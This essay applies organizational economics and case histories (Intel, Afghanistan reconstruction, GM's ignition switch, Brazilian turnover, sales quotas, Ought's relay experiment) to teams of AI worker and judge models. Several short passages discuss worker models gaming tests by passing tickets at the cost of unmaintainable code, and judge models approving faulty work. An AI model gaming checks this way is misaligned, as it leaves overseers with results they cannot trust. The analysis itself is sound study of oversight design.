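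Kreps's argument depends mainly on the assumption that whoever could damage the firm's name also owns it, which is seldom true of employees. A bank teller can hurt the bank's reputation but can't sell it, so the bank's owners have to use supervision, pay and the threat of dismissal to get tellers to care about it. The argument is therefore more convincing about why owners care about the distant future than about why tellers do. A worker model doesn't own the name either, and it has no pay or threat of dismissal to motivate it. The company that sells the system may have a valuable name, which would give the company, though not the worker model, a reason to care about results.

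### What a bonus leaves out

If owners have to pass their concern down, the obvious method is to pay for results, but many jobs have several results, some much harder to measure than others. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) showed how badly a bonus can go wrong in such a job.

They treated attention as a single stock that an employee can divide among tasks, so that an hour on one task is as tiring as an hour on another. They also assumed, unlike most earlier theorists, that people will do a certain amount of work for a fixed wage. Up to that amount, employees don't mind which task they do, so they do whichever the employer prefers.

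Suppose a machine operator is willing to work ten hours a day without a bonus, and the value to the firm is the hours spent on output multiplied by the hours spent maintaining the machine. The employer asks for five hours of each, which yields a value of 25. The employer, who can measure output but not maintenance, then adds a bonus for output. The operator now works twelve hours and spends all of them on output, because moving an hour from maintenance to output takes no extra effort and earns more money. Although the operator works harder, the value falls to zero, so the agency loss is the full 25.

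A smaller bonus would not help, because an hour spent on the machine would still pay less than an hour spent on output. Holmstrom and Milgrom proved that when the unmeasured task is essential, the best contract of this kind contains no bonus, even for an employee who doesn't mind risk.

Ordinary incentive theory gives a different answer because it looks at one task at a time. If tasks don't compete for attention and the errors in measuring them are unrelated, the best bonus rate for a task is

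$$\alpha = \frac{B'}{1 + r\,C''\,\sigma^2}$$

where $B'$ is the value to the employer of a little more effort, $r$ is the employee's dislike of risk, $C''$ is how quickly extra effort becomes burdensome, and $\sigma^2$ is the error in measuring performance. A poor measure of output lowers the bonus for output. Once the tasks do compete for attention, a poor measure of *maintenance* lowers the bonus for output as well. An employer therefore can't set a sensible bonus for a task by studying that task alone.

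The harm the bonus does depends on how the tasks affect each other. Holmstrom and Milgrom discussed proposals to pay teachers by their students' scores on tests of basic skills. If teaching basic skills takes time from teaching students to reason, the bonus weakens the teaching of reasoning. The bonus is more attractive if teaching one makes it easier to teach the other.

The neglected task is often the long-term one, because a machine's output this month is easy to count but the wear that will shorten its life is not. Holmstrom and Milgrom used this to explain why otherwise very similar fast-food restaurants rewarded the people running them differently. At chains such as McDonald's and Burger King, franchisees paid royalties of at most 10% of sales and kept the rest, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit bonus for sales or profit. A franchisee owns much of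 the restaurant's future value and will look after it without being told. A salaried manager doesn't own that value, so a strong bonus for this year's sales would draw attention away from protecting it. On this account, weak incentives inside firms help protect the long term.

The theory also suggests two alternatives for an employer. One is to put the easily measured tasks in one job, with a strong bonus, and the rest in another. This works only if the tasks can be separated, so it cannot help with speed and care in writing the same piece of software. The other is to forbid workers from using their time for other things, which helps more when their work is harder to measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom thought that the rigid rules of bureaucracies might be a reasonable response to bad measurement.

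The benefits of the fixed wage depend on the operator's willingness to do unrewarded work in the proportions the employer wants. Training may give a worker model that willingness, but training that rewards only passed tests could act like the bonus on output. Whatever the tests leave out would then need separate checks. Forbidding access to a file or tool works whether or not the model has that willingness.

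### Borrowing from next year

The operator's employer had set the wrong bonus. *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (Stein, 1989) describes a case in which everyone reasons correctly and the company still sacrifices long-term value.

In Stein's account, a company's earnings are partly lasting and partly luck, and nobody can observe the two separately. Investors use this year's earnings to forecast later ones. Managers can raise this year's figure by "borrowing" from next year's, for example by cutting service that would have kept clients loyal. The first cuts sacrifice projects that earn just the return investors require, and further cuts sacrifice increasingly profitable ones. Investors can't see this borrowing directly, because spending less on clients looks like lower operating costs.

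Managers care about long-run earnings, but they also expect to sell some of their stock at today's price. They go on borrowing until

$$c'(b) = \frac{1+r}{1-\pi}\left(1 + \frac{\pi\,\alpha_0}{r}\right)$$

Here $c'(b)$ is the amount of next year's earnings managers give up for the last dollar moved into this year, $r$ is the return investors require, $\pi$ is the share of their stock managers will sell now, and $\alpha_0$ is the weight investors put on current earnings when they forecast future ones. If managers sell nothing, $\pi$ is zero and $c'(b)$ is $1+r$, which is the right amount for the company. The table gives other cases with $r$ at 10%.

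| Share of stock sold now | Weight on current earnings | Projects sacrificed if they return less than |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | any | 10% |
| 2% | 0.5 | 23% |
| 10% | 0.1 | 34% |
| 10% | 0.5 | 83% |

The numbers rise so fast because investors treat part of any increase as permanent. If they give this year's earnings a weight of one half in their forecasts, an extra dollar of earnings this year raises the forecast for every future year by 50 cents, which adds $5 to the stock price at a 10% discount rate. This tempts even a manager who is selling only a tenth of their stock.

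Investors aren't fooled, because they know managers borrow, and they work out how much and subtract it from reported earnings. But they would subtract it from an honest company's earnings too, since they can't tell which company is honest. If they expect every company to have added 5 million, one that added nothing looks 5 million worse than it is. All the managers would gain if they could credibly promise to stop.

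The economist Michael Jensen had argued that managers who care about the stock price will look after the long run, because investors see through tricks. Stein replied that managers can still have reason to use a trick that investors see through. Jensen also pointed out that stock prices tend to rise when companies announce new investments, which seems odd if pressure from the stock market leads managers to invest too little. Stein answered that if managers reject any project that returns less than 83%, the projects they accept must be very good, and investors should welcome the news. Prices can therefore rise on these announcements even when managers are investing far too little.

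This makes Stein's theory hard to refute, which is partly a weakness. It does predict that managers should first cut spending that accountants can't distinguish from running costs, rather than new factories, which everybody can see. It also predicts that young companies whose earnings will depend on a product they haven't yet developed should feel less pressure, because their current earnings carry little information. Surveys and field data are needed to show how many managers behave this way.

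In both Kreps's and Stein's accounts, somebody will soon sell a stake in something long-lived. The coming sale makes Kreps's seller careful, because the buyer of a name finds out about cheating before paying for it. It makes Stein's manager careless, because the buyer of a stock finds out too late that the manager has borrowed from future earnings. Owning a long-lived asset gives short-term people a reason to act for the long term only to the extent that buyers can see what they have done to it.

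A worker model that aims only to get its ticket passed resembles a manager who is about to sell all of his stock. This is the case in which $\pi$ approaches 1 and the right-hand side of Stein's formula grows without limit, so the worker would accept any later harm, such as code that nobody can maintain, to pass today. Developers would have to train it to aim at something better, or check for problems that the tests don't reveal.

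### What each level loses

An order can also go wrong when nobody has a bad motive. In *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (1967), Oliver Williamson measured control by the fraction $a$ of a superior's intentions that a subordinate effectively carries out. *Control loss* is what goes missing as orders and information pass between levels. Williamson held that it would occur even if subordinates had exactly the same aims as their superiors, and that different aims make it worse.

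Williamson's evidence came from the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, who had people pass on a story or a picture in a chain, each working from the previous person's version. Names and numbers rarely lasted more than a few steps, and opinions sometimes turned into their opposites. In one chain, eighteen people redrew a picture of an owl, and the last drawing was recognizably a cat. Participants were often satisfied that they had passed on everything important.

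If the same fraction survives each handover, and nothing later repairs the damage, then $a^n$ of the original intention survives $n$ handovers.

| Handovers | $a = 0.90$ | $a = 0.95$ | $a = 0.99$ |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.97 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.90 |

Even if each subordinate gets nine things in ten right, five successive handovers lose about two fifths of what the leader wanted. Small improvements also compound, so raising $a$ from 0.90 to 0.99 matters a great deal to the head of a large agency but little to a foreman with one crew.

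The number of handovers depends on how many people each manager supervises. If every manager has ten subordinates, a site with 9,000 workers needs about four handovers, which leaves 66% of the intention when $a$ is 0.90. With five subordinates each, it needs about six, which leaves 53%. But managers with fewer subordinates have more time for each, and if that raises $a$ to a little over 0.93, the taller hierarchy preserves just as much of the intention.

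Williamson concluded that control loss limits how large a firm can profitably become. Suppose each manager has ten subordinates, and each handover of instructions between levels preserves 90% of workers' useful output. An extra level then multiplies the workforce by ten but its useful output by only nine. After seven handovers, useful output per worker falls to 48% of its level under perfect direction. If a worker costs half of what a perfectly directed worker would produce, the firm loses money on every worker, even before it pays its managers.

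Critics have disputed the assumption that errors simply pile up. Calvo and Wellisz (1978) showed that the limit on a firm's size depends on how it supervises employees. If employees can't tell when someone is monitoring them, a taller hierarchy need not restrict the firm's size. In *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability*, van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn (2015) defend Williamson and cite a later mathematical refutation of Calvo and Wellisz's result. The two sides are partly discussing different problems, because unpredictable checks can make an idle employee work but do nothing for a hard-working one who has misunderstood the order.

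Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn also reject the idea that monitoring could cancel out errors in transmission, arguing that a copy can't be more faithful than its original. That is true of a rumor but less true of an organization that writes things down, because anyone who still has the first version can correct the fifth. Simon's shipwright works from the designers' own drawing, however many managers stand between them. So $a^n$ is a good description where each level restates the order in its own words, but too pessimistic where the original is passed along with it. Even then, somebody has to turn a general order into specific ones, and can get it wrong at each step. Levels may also exist for reasons besides relaying orders. In Luis Garicano's theory of hierarchies, they handle progressively harder problems.

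Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn go further than Williamson and conjecture that every organization eventually becomes uncontrollable, even if nothing around it changes. They mean that control falls so low that the leader lacks the information needed to find out what is wrong. They support the conjecture with a computer simulation in which the quality of communication varies at random. But if control fluctuates at random and can't recover once it falls to some level, we should expect it to reach that level eventually. How much this matters for a forty-year plan depends on whether it takes ten years or a thousand.

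Control loss can occur without wages, careers or conflicts of interest, so of all these theories Williamson's applies most directly to worker models. Cursor's planners and workers form a shallow hierarchy, which limits the loss. A developer can also attach the original instructions to every ticket, though this takes up space in each worker's context. Developers would have to measure whether $a$ is nearer 0.90 or 0.99 for a given system.

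### Supervisors who side with the staff

Supervision is the usual remedy for most of these failures, but a supervisor is also an employee. In *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, Jean Tirole (1985) considered an owner, a supervisor and a worker, and asked what happens when the supervisor and the worker can secretly do each other favors.

In Tirole's example, a worker makes parts, some of them faulty. The owner sees only that parts have arrived. A production engineer inspects a sample and reports the number of faults. If secret favors are impossible, the owner can simply pay the engineer a fixed salary. The engineer then has no reason to lie, and the owner can base the worker's pay on the report.

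Now suppose the worker can secretly pay the engineer, and each reported fault costs the worker $100. The worker can offer the engineer $50 to overlook a fault, which leaves both better off. The owner can't solve this by rewarding the engineer for reporting faults, because the engineer and the worker can always choose the report that earns them the most money in total and then split it. If their joint pay falls as reported faults rise, they will report none. If it doesn't fall, they have no joint reason to make good parts. The owner therefore learns nothing, however large the reward, and has no reason to hire an engineer.

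Tirole stressed that this was an extreme case. If the owner can see something else connected with quality, such as customers' complaints, the owner can tie the engineer's pay to it, which gives the engineer a reason to be strict. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, added the possibility that the worker pays the supervisor in advance not to look. They found that the owner can ignore this form of collusion if supervision is likely to produce information cheaply.

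As evidence that supervisors and workers form alliances, Tirole cited the French sociologist Michel Crozier. Crozier found that foremen in the organizations he studied, including the state tobacco monopoly, usually took the employees' side, so it was very hard to get information about the workshops from them. Such allies mostly trade favors rather than cash, and people who will work together for years have many ways to repay a favor. Tirole therefore thought that long relationships have a drawback, and that this might be why firms bring in outside consultants and governments move civil servants from post to post. It may also be why organizations rely on impersonal rules, which leave a supervisor with fewer favors to offer.

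This is in direct tension with Cremer. The overlapping careers that let two colleagues keep up a habit of hard work would equally let them keep up a habit of false reports, and Kandori's theorem covers both. A firm that rotates its inspectors gives up some cooperation to get more honest information, and there is no general reason to expect the trade to be worthwhile in every job.

A judge model that ends when it has delivered its verdict can't collect a favor later, so Tirole's mechanism is missing unless training has given the judge a reason to help the worker. But a judge can also approve faulty work without getting anything in return, for instance because it makes the same mistake as the worker. Neither rotation nor a ban on side payments would help with that, so the developer would need other evidence of quality, such as customer complaints.

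## Case histories and field data from firms and governments

Records of real organizations provide evidence on whether people focused on the short term serve long-term goals in practice. Some studies follow a single firm or agency closely for years, and others measure one effect across many people or places.

### How Intel left memory chips

Intel started in 1968 to make memory chips. Its share of the market for DRAM, the most common kind of computer memory, fell from over 80% in 1974 to about 1% ten years later. Senior managers still thought of Intel as a memory company and did not decide to give up DRAM until 1985, when most of its factories were already making other things.

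Robert Burgelman, a management scholar at Stanford, reconstructed Intel's shift from memory chips to microprocessors in *Fading Memories* (1994), using company records and interviews with managers. Intel made several products from silicon wafers in the same factories. Each month, planners and finance staff divided the wafers among the products, using a rule that favored whichever product earned the most per wafer. Japanese competition had pushed down the price of memory, so more and more of the wafers went to microprocessors.

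Suppose a factory has 1,000 wafers a month, and a wafer earns $300 as microprocessors but $100 as memory. If customers order 400 wafers of microprocessors a month, the planners fill those orders first and leave 600 wafers for memory. If monthly microprocessor orders grow by 100 wafers each year, the factory will stop making memory in six years, although the planners have never looked beyond the current month's orders.

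The Intel case supports the strong form of the existence proof better than a building project does, because nobody applying the rule needed to know what Intel would be selling in 1990. But the rule was based only on current margins, so it would also have moved Intel out of a new product that earned little at the time and would matter greatly in ten years. It worked out well because the higher-margin product also had the better future.

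The rule didn't complete the exit either, because Intel kept funding research into new memory chips until its top managers ended that research. Burgelman's *Process model of strategic business exit* (1996) therefore attributes different parts of the exit to different levels of management, and describes how the company internally redirected its resources and skills towards more promising businesses.

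The strategy scholar Richard Rumelt gives the leaders a larger part in his essay *Intel's Fall From Grace*. In his account, Andrew Grove and Robert Noyce begin to discuss leaving memory after layoffs and plant closures, and the choice is easier because microprocessors are profitable and growing. (In Grove's memoir, the conversation is with Gordon Moore instead.) Rumelt's account is compatible with one that emphasizes the planners, who had made the leaders' eventual decision much less costly by moving capacity early. A single case can't settle whether Intel would have left memory without the rule, or how much later it would have done so.

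### Twenty one-year efforts in Afghanistan

The United States spent 20 years and $145 billion trying to rebuild Afghanistan. Congress created the office of the Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR) to oversee the spending. SIGAR's *What We Need to Learn* (2021) draws on more than 760 interviews and 13 years of the office's audits. SIGAR's staff concluded that the effort had been more like twenty one-year campaigns than a single long one.

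Civilian and military staff typically served for less than a year. By the time they understood the job and had built relationships with Afghans, they were preparing to leave, and their successors repeated their mistakes. In 2013, newly arrived staff at the command that equipped the Afghan forces asked for $195.2 million worth of specialized cargo trucks. They didn't know that their predecessors had made an identical request, which the White House had approved. They bought the trucks, although the Afghan government did not need them. In 2016, another new group requested ammunition that the previous group had judged unnecessary.

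In Weber's account of bureaucracy, a successor picks up the file and continues the work. Somebody must have had a record of the first truck order, since the White House had approved it, but the record didn't reach the people placing the second. Continuity therefore depends on newcomers knowing that the file exists and having time to read it, as well as on someone keeping it.

Deadlines were also short. In the early years, military planners expected American troops to leave by 2004, and for much of the time after that, officials still expected to leave soon. The National Security Council told USAID, the American foreign aid agency, to build a road from Kabul to Kandahar, although the head of USAID objected. The builders sacrificed quality to finish before the 2004 elections, and USAID paid for the road partly by cutting its agriculture and governance programs.

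SIGAR found that agencies judged projects by the number completed and the dollars spent, and seldom by whether anyone still used them. One former USAID official recalled infantry commanders asking for the money to stop because they had to look for things to spend it on. An officer who worked on local projects in eastern Afghanistan said the current projects left no time to check on those that predecessors had finished. The Defense Department spent $549 million on transport planes that flew well in their first year but proved impossible to sustain. It sold them as scrap for $40,257 six years after delivery.

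Longer postings would not have solved this part of the problem, because an official who stayed for twenty years would have had the same reason to spend money if superiors still counted dollars spent. Short tenure led to the waste on the cargo trucks, and a short deadline led to the waste on the road.

Nobody was effectively in charge of the whole American effort to rebuild Afghanistan. The State Department had the formal lead but lacked the staff and expertise, while the Defense Department had the resources but was not suited to rebuilding an economy or a government. In 2005 a presidential directive created a coordinator at the State Department without giving the post clear authority over other agencies. At the height of the troop surge, the United States had 99,800 troops in Afghanistan and just under 600 USAID staff, so in practice the military often decided where projects went.

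SIGAR's staff met no policymaker who thought the United States should be deeply involved in Afghanistan for 20 years, yet a chain of decisions kept it there that long. An organization can therefore sustain an effort for two decades without being far-sighted. Officials extended the effort a year at a time without collectively pursuing a stable goal.

It is impossible to tell from this evidence how much of the failure was due to rotation. The country was at war, corruption was widespread, and the aims of the mission kept changing. For about a decade, American reconstruction funding also exceeded 45% of Afghanistan's GDP, more than economists generally think a country can absorb. SIGAR had no similar mission with three-year postings for comparison, and an inspector general's job is to look for waste, though it did record gains, including lower child mortality and higher literacy. The duplicated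 truck order is better evidence about rotation than the overall result, because the mistake can be traced to the handover.

### General Motors and the ignition switch

General Motors took about a decade to recall cars with a fatal defect, even though some of the people involved stayed for years. The ignition switch in the Chevrolet Cobalt and several other models turned so easily that a knock from the driver's knee could move the key from "run" to "accessory" while the car was moving. The engine then stalled, the driver lost power steering and power brakes, and the airbags would not deploy in a crash. GM acknowledged over 50 crashes and at least 13 deaths, according to MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014). A compensation fund later accepted claims for 124 deaths.

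GM hired the lawyer Anton Valukas to find out why the recall had taken so long. His firm interviewed more than 230 witnesses and collected over 41 million documents. His findings, which he presented to the board and then to the Senate, show how one employee after another handled the defect.

In February 2002, before GM's Cobalt went on sale, an engineer at the ignition switch supplier reported a turning resistance as low as 9.5 newton-centimetres. GM's specification was 20, and the lowest acceptable value was 15. According to Electronic Design's *Report details engineering's role in GM Cobalt switch defect*, the supplier's engineer warned that a fix could damage the switch or impair its electrical functions. The GM engineer responsible for the switch put electrical performance first and accepted the low resistance. Valukas testified that this engineer made the decision alone and that later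 investigators of the Cobalt did not know about it until 2013 (*Testimony of Anton R. Valukas*, 2014).

GM's engineers soon learned that cars were stalling, but they treated this as a matter of "customer convenience" (Valukas report, quoted in GM Authority, 2014). They believed a driver could still steer a stalled car to the side of the road. They did not know that turning the key to "accessory" also disabled the airbags, although the airbag system worked that way by design.

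Two committees then considered what to do. According to Valukas (2014), in *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company*, one brought together engineers from different vehicle systems so that somebody would notice if a problem in one system affected another. In February 2005, GM warned dealers, but not owners, that the engine could stall, and suggested that customers take unnecessary items off their key rings. In March, the engineers presented two possible "best solutions" to the committee, neither of which improved the switch.

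GM decided that no solution was "an acceptable business case", according to a statement at an April 2014 hearing of the U.S. House of Representatives. That is a sensible test for an inconvenience, but American law requires manufacturers to repair safety defects at their own expense. Because the engineers had classified the stall as an inconvenience, the committees asked whether a fix made business sense, and a committee could do its job carefully and still leave the switch as it was.

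The classification also affected what GM told people outside the company. In a draft of its December 2005 bulletin to dealers, GM wrote that cars could "stall". It left the word out of the final version, which also went to the federal safety regulator. CNNMoney's *GM deleted references to engines stalling* (2014) quotes Valukas's explanation that GM regarded "stall" as a "hot" word because it might suggest the cars needed a recall.

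In 2006, the engineer who had approved the weak switch approved a stronger one but kept the same part number. This made the defect much harder to find. Later investigators saw that accidents differed markedly between cars made before and after the 2008 model year, but their records showed no change to the switch.

As early as 2007, people outside GM connected the switch with the airbags, and GM's staff began to notice that airbags were failing to deploy. By 2011 the staff knew that the switch might be to blame, and an outside lawyer had warned that GM could face punitive damages. The engineer told them that the switch had never changed. In 2013, an expert working for a plaintiff's lawyer took old and new switches apart and compared them. GM took another ten months to announce a recall.

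At General Motors, people with different tasks each handled part of the safety problem. One engineer looked after the switch, committees weighed the cost of repairs, investigators studied the airbags, and lawyers handled claims. Atlanta Black Star's *General Motors Inquiry Cites Years of Negligence Regarding Fatal Defect* quotes Valukas as saying that the switch passed through "an astonishing number of committees" and that it was impossible to identify who had made the decisions. In Simon's terms, the switch and the airbags were treated as separate subsystems even though they interacted strongly. A team of worker models could fail to enforce a safety constraint in the same way if one model recorded a problem as minor and the others never received the evidence.

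How much of this was due to narrow roles is disputed. The Center for Auto Safety (2014), a consumer group, accused Valukas of writing what amounted to a defense of GM against criminal charges. It claimed that the investigation had left out documents showing that top managers regarded stalling as a safety defect. If so, some people knew enough to act, and scattered knowledge was less of a problem. In a 2015 settlement with federal prosecutors, GM admitted that it had failed to disclose the defect to the regulator from about 2012. Narrow roles explain the mistakes of 2005 fairly well, but they explain much less of the delay in the last two years, when people had most of the facts.

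The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Committee Report Details NHTSA Failures in GM Ignition Switch Recall* (2014) reports that the federal regulator, an outside check on GM, also missed opportunities to identify the defect. GM put its safety processes under a single leader while Valukas was still investigating, and dismissed 15 employees after receiving his findings, according to DBusiness' *GM Receives 'Brutally Tough' and 'Deeply Troubling' Report*. Appointing a single leader directly addresses divided responsibility, provided that the leader hears about defects that someone lower down has labelled an inconvenience.

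### What turnover does to schools

So much seemed to go wrong at once in Afghanistan that the effect of staff turnover is hard to isolate. An ideal experiment would replace the staff of some offices at random and leave others alone. Akhtari, Moreira and Trucco (2022), in *Political Turnover, Bureaucratic Turnover, and the Quality of Public Services*, found something close to this in Brazil, where a new mayor's party often replaces municipal employees.

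They used a regression discontinuity design, comparing towns where the governing party had narrowly lost an election with towns where it had narrowly won. When a few votes decide the result, the two groups should be much the same on average, so a later difference between them is likely to be an effect of the change of party. Towns that change parties by a landslide probably differ in many other ways from towns that don't.

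After a change of party, new people arrived in many municipal services, not only in management. Akhtari, Moreira and Trucco's earlier working paper, *Political Turnover and Bureaucratic Disruption*, reports that the share of new employees was 11 percentage points higher in towns with a new party in office. Test scores in municipal schools were 0.05 to 0.08 standard deviations lower. The same towns' non-municipal schools showed no such drop, so a town-wide problem such as a recession is unlikely to be the cause.

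Gallegos (2023), in *Political Turnover Negatively Affects the Quality of Public Services*, repeated the analysis and got the same main results, with minor computational differences. This makes an error in the original calculations unlikely, but it is not independent evidence from another country.

The effect is real but fairly small. If scores follow a normal distribution, a fall of this size would move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 47th or 48th. A school evidently continues to work much as before when many of its staff change, as Weber would have expected. The buildings, timetables, textbooks and remaining teachers all stay.

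The estimate also includes effects other than the loss of experienced people, because a new party may choose less qualified replacements, hire its supporters, or change how it runs the schools. Ordinary resignations, spread over the year and followed by a proper handover, might do less harm. A year of lessons is also easier to take over than a half-finished reconstruction program whose purpose only the last official understood.

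### Quotas and quarterly earnings

Even long-serving employees can sacrifice the future if their employer measures them over a short period. Larkin (2014), in *The Cost of High-Powered Incentives*, studied salespeople at a leading business software vendor, which raised a salesperson's commission rate as their total sales for the period grew. They timed their deals to take advantage of this, and agreed to much lower prices in quarters when they had a financial reason to close. Larkin estimated that the mispricing cost the vendor 6% to 8% of its revenue.

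For example, suppose a salesperson earns a 5% commission on the first $1 million of sales in a quarter and 20% on anything above that. If they have already reached $1 million, a $500,000 deal would earn them $100,000 now, but only $25,000 as the first deal of the next quarter. They could offer the customer a 20% discount to sign immediately and still earn $80,000, which is $55,000 more than if they waited. The company would receive $100,000 less from the customer and pay $55,000 more in commission.

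Larkin checked whether the vendor simply wanted to charge some customers less, and found that this didn't explain the pattern. The study covers only one company, and the loss has to be weighed against any extra effort that the commissions produced.

These salespeople could plan ahead, since timing a deal well required them to think about the next quarter as well as the current one. A short measurement period was still enough to cause the damage. The problem was what the employer rewarded, much like the problem in the multitask model, where a bonus draws effort away from whatever it leaves out.

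Managers who are supposed to take the longer view may not correct the problem, because they have quotas too and may have the same deadline as their staff. Benson (2013), in *Do Agents Game Their Agents' Behavior?*, used data from 244 firms to study sales managers who were close to their own targets. These managers had a personal reason to keep weak salespeople and give them lower quotas. In Benson's draft estimates, this incentive accounted for 13% to 15% of the quota adjustments and retentions among poor performers.

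For a firm's top managers, the quarterly earnings target is the equivalent of a sales quota. Stein's model predicts that managers will give up long-term value to raise current earnings, but it doesn't show how many do. Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005) surveyed financial executives at 401 firms for *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting*, and 78% said they would give up economic value to keep earnings smooth. Most of these had a small sacrifice in mind.

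About 80% of the executives also said they would cut spending on research, advertising, maintenance and the like to meet an earnings target, and about 55% would delay a new project even if that slightly reduced the firm's value. This fits Stein's prediction that managers will first cut spending that outsiders can't easily distinguish from ordinary running costs. The executives were more reluctant to adjust the accounts, perhaps because the Enron fraud was still recent. Many thought they were choosing the lesser evil, since investors punish even a small miss severely.

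Graham and colleagues had a low overall response rate of 10.4%, with 267 replies from 3,174 e-mailed executives and another 134 paper forms collected at a conference. The true share of those asked who would sacrifice value could range from about 8%, if every executive who didn't respond would have refused, to about 98%, if all of them would have agreed. Neither extreme is plausible, but the 78% shouldn't be read as a precise estimate for all firms. The researchers also pointed out that executives may repeat what they learned in business school, or act differently from how they say they would. On the other hand, people seldom claim to damage their own companies to look good.

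*Value Destruction and Financial Reporting Decisions*, a later article by Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal, concludes that firms trying to hit earnings targets destroy more value than the well-known frauds of the time did. That conclusion goes well beyond the survey, which counted the executives who would make a sacrifice but didn't measure how many dollars they gave up.

*Earnings Quality*, a newer survey of 169 chief financial officers by Dichev, Graham and colleagues (2012), estimated that about 20% of firms manage earnings. This figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier survey's 78%, because that survey asked executives what they would be willing to do, while the newer one asked them to estimate how many firms were actually misrepresenting their performance. For example, an executive who cut the maintenance budget to meet a target could count toward the 78% even if their firm wasn't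 misrepresenting its performance.

### Survivors, disasters and hindsight

Studies of long-lived companies leave out the companies that closed. Suppose 1,000 firms each have a 5% chance of closing every year, whatever their managers do. About 77 will remain after fifty years, and about six after a century. Each of the six could credit its survival to its founders' vision, although vision made no difference in this example. To find out whether long-range planning helps, a researcher would have to compare firms that planned with firms that didn't, including those that failed. Intel is also a survivor, and a firm that followed the same allocation rule out of its best business and into bankruptcy would probably have been studied less.

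Official inquiries have the opposite selection bias, because they are usually opened after something has gone wrong. The GM inquiry collected 41 million documents about a switch that committees had failed to fix on time. Those committees must have dealt with many other defects, and without knowing how many they handled correctly, we can't say how often divided responsibility led to a failure. Every large carmaker also divides its engineering among specialists, so the case shows how narrow roles can contribute to a disaster, but not that a company organized differently would have had fewer.

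Hindsight also makes organizations look more purposeful than they were. Someone who knew only that Intel moved from memory to microprocessors and then grew enormously could easily assume it had followed a long-range plan. Burgelman's interviews were valuable because they uncovered a monthly planning meeting instead, but he had to rely on managers who already knew the outcome. The same bias makes failures look more foolish. In 2005, the connection between a loose key and an airbag was one fact among thousands that a GM engineer might have looked up.

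The Brazilian study avoids most of these problems because it includes towns regardless of what happened to their schools afterwards. But it addresses a much narrower question, which is how a change of party affects test scores. Its method relies on close elections, so it cannot show what would have happened to Intel under another rule.

### Records, continuity and responsibility

The cases suggest that narrowly tasked people can sustain a long effort when they have usable records, enough continuity, and someone responsible for the whole effort. Intel had all three to some degree, while the American effort in Afghanistan lacked them all. Intel's planners could compare figures every month, many of its managers stayed, and its leaders had the authority to finish what the rule had begun.

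GM is more informative because it had continuity but lacked accurate information and any one person who had to decide whether the car as a whole was safe. The engineer who approved the ignition switch in 2002 was still there years later to answer questions about it, but those answers were misleading, and so was the part number. Continuity was not enough, and it may even have helped to hide the mistake, since a successor would have had less reason to defend the original decision.

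There are too few cases to tell whether all three conditions are necessary. The Brazilian result suggests that an organization with settled routines can lose much of its continuity and suffer only modestly. The three conditions are also not sufficient. The software vendor in Larkin's study presumably had good sales records, and the executives in the earnings survey shared responsibility for the whole firm, but both had reasons to favor the current quarter.

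For an AI system, records are the easiest of these to supply. A worker model starts each ticket with only the information about earlier work that somebody has passed on, as an American officer did at the start of a posting in Kabul. A developer can give the model the relevant history every time, which would probably have prevented the second truck order. It would not have solved GM's problem, because even a careful reading of the parts database would have led a model to conclude, as the investigators did, that the switch had never changed.

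## Trials in which many short contributions must finish one long task

Experimenters can control how long each contributor works on a problem and how much the contributor knows about it. Nobody at Intel or General Motors set out to vary either. Some experimenters have given each contributor a small piece of a long task, made them hand over the result, and checked whether the group could finish. The earlier trials used people, and the later ones used AI models.

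### Ten-minute turns

From September to November 2018, the research organization Ought had programmers work on problems in relay. The first player received a problem, a shared document for notes and a code editor. After ten minutes, another player who had seen none of the earlier work took over the notes and the code. A relay ended when a player found the right answer, but most relays never reached one.

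The problems came from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that checks answers automatically. One problem is to find how many ways 100 can be written as a sum of at least two positive integers. Ought estimated that one of its players working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes per problem. Altogether, 103 volunteer programmers worked for 48 hours, started 40 problems and solved four.

The relay took 12 hours of work per solution, but this figure makes it look worse than it was. The average problem got 72 minutes of work, and 15 of the 40 had chains of five people or fewer. One programmer given the same time would also have left many of the problems unfinished. The results on individual problems are more informative than the overall figure.

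| Problem | Ten-minute turns | Total time at most | Result |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Prize Strings | 3 | 30 minutes | Solved |
| Empty Chairs | 7 | 1 hour 10 minutes | Unsolved, after significant progress |
| A Scoop of Blancmange | 13 | 2 hours 10 minutes | Unsolved, with an answer wrong by 0.00000001 |
| Pandigital Step Numbers | 41 | 6 hours 50 minutes | Unsolved, with a one-line bug |

The players solved Prize Strings about as fast as one person might have. On Pandigital Step Numbers, they spent more than four times as long as Ought's highest estimate for a person working alone. Someone wrote a line that wrongly marked a number's first digit as "False", and it was still there when the last of the 41 players finished. To find the error, a player had to understand the problem, the notes and the program, and then question a line that looked finished, all within ten minutes.

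Suppose a problem needs 40 minutes of productive work, and each new player must spend the first $r$ minutes of a ten-minute turn reading. The relay then needs $40/(10-r)$ turns, which is five if reading takes two minutes and twenty if it takes eight. If reading takes all ten minutes, the relay never finishes, however many people join. Someone working alone has to do the reading only once.

One participant reported that some problems came with a ten-page document and no clear next step, and that a few took the whole turn to read. Progress was best when the previous player had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers, that the next player could do without understanding the rest. Whatever a player had understood but not written down was lost when the turn ended. The players noticed this and began labelling notes to show which ones later players could skip. On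 one problem, they spent several turns just tidying up.

Ought tested *factored cognition*, the idea that people or machines can solve complex thinking tasks by dividing them into parts that make sense on their own. The idea matters to AI developers partly because examples of what a person does in ten minutes are much easier to collect than examples of what a person does in ten years. If short pieces of work can add up to a long one, developers could train a model on the short pieces.

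The relay was a harsh test of the idea, since nobody divided the problems in advance and the players had to work out how to divide them during ten-minute turns. Ought called it exploratory. The players had no practice at working this way, a few of them did much of the work, and nobody ran a proper comparison with solo programmers. Ought concluded only that inexperienced players are probably less efficient in a relay than alone on problems like these. In 2019, Ought moved on to software that divides a task into a tree of separate questions.

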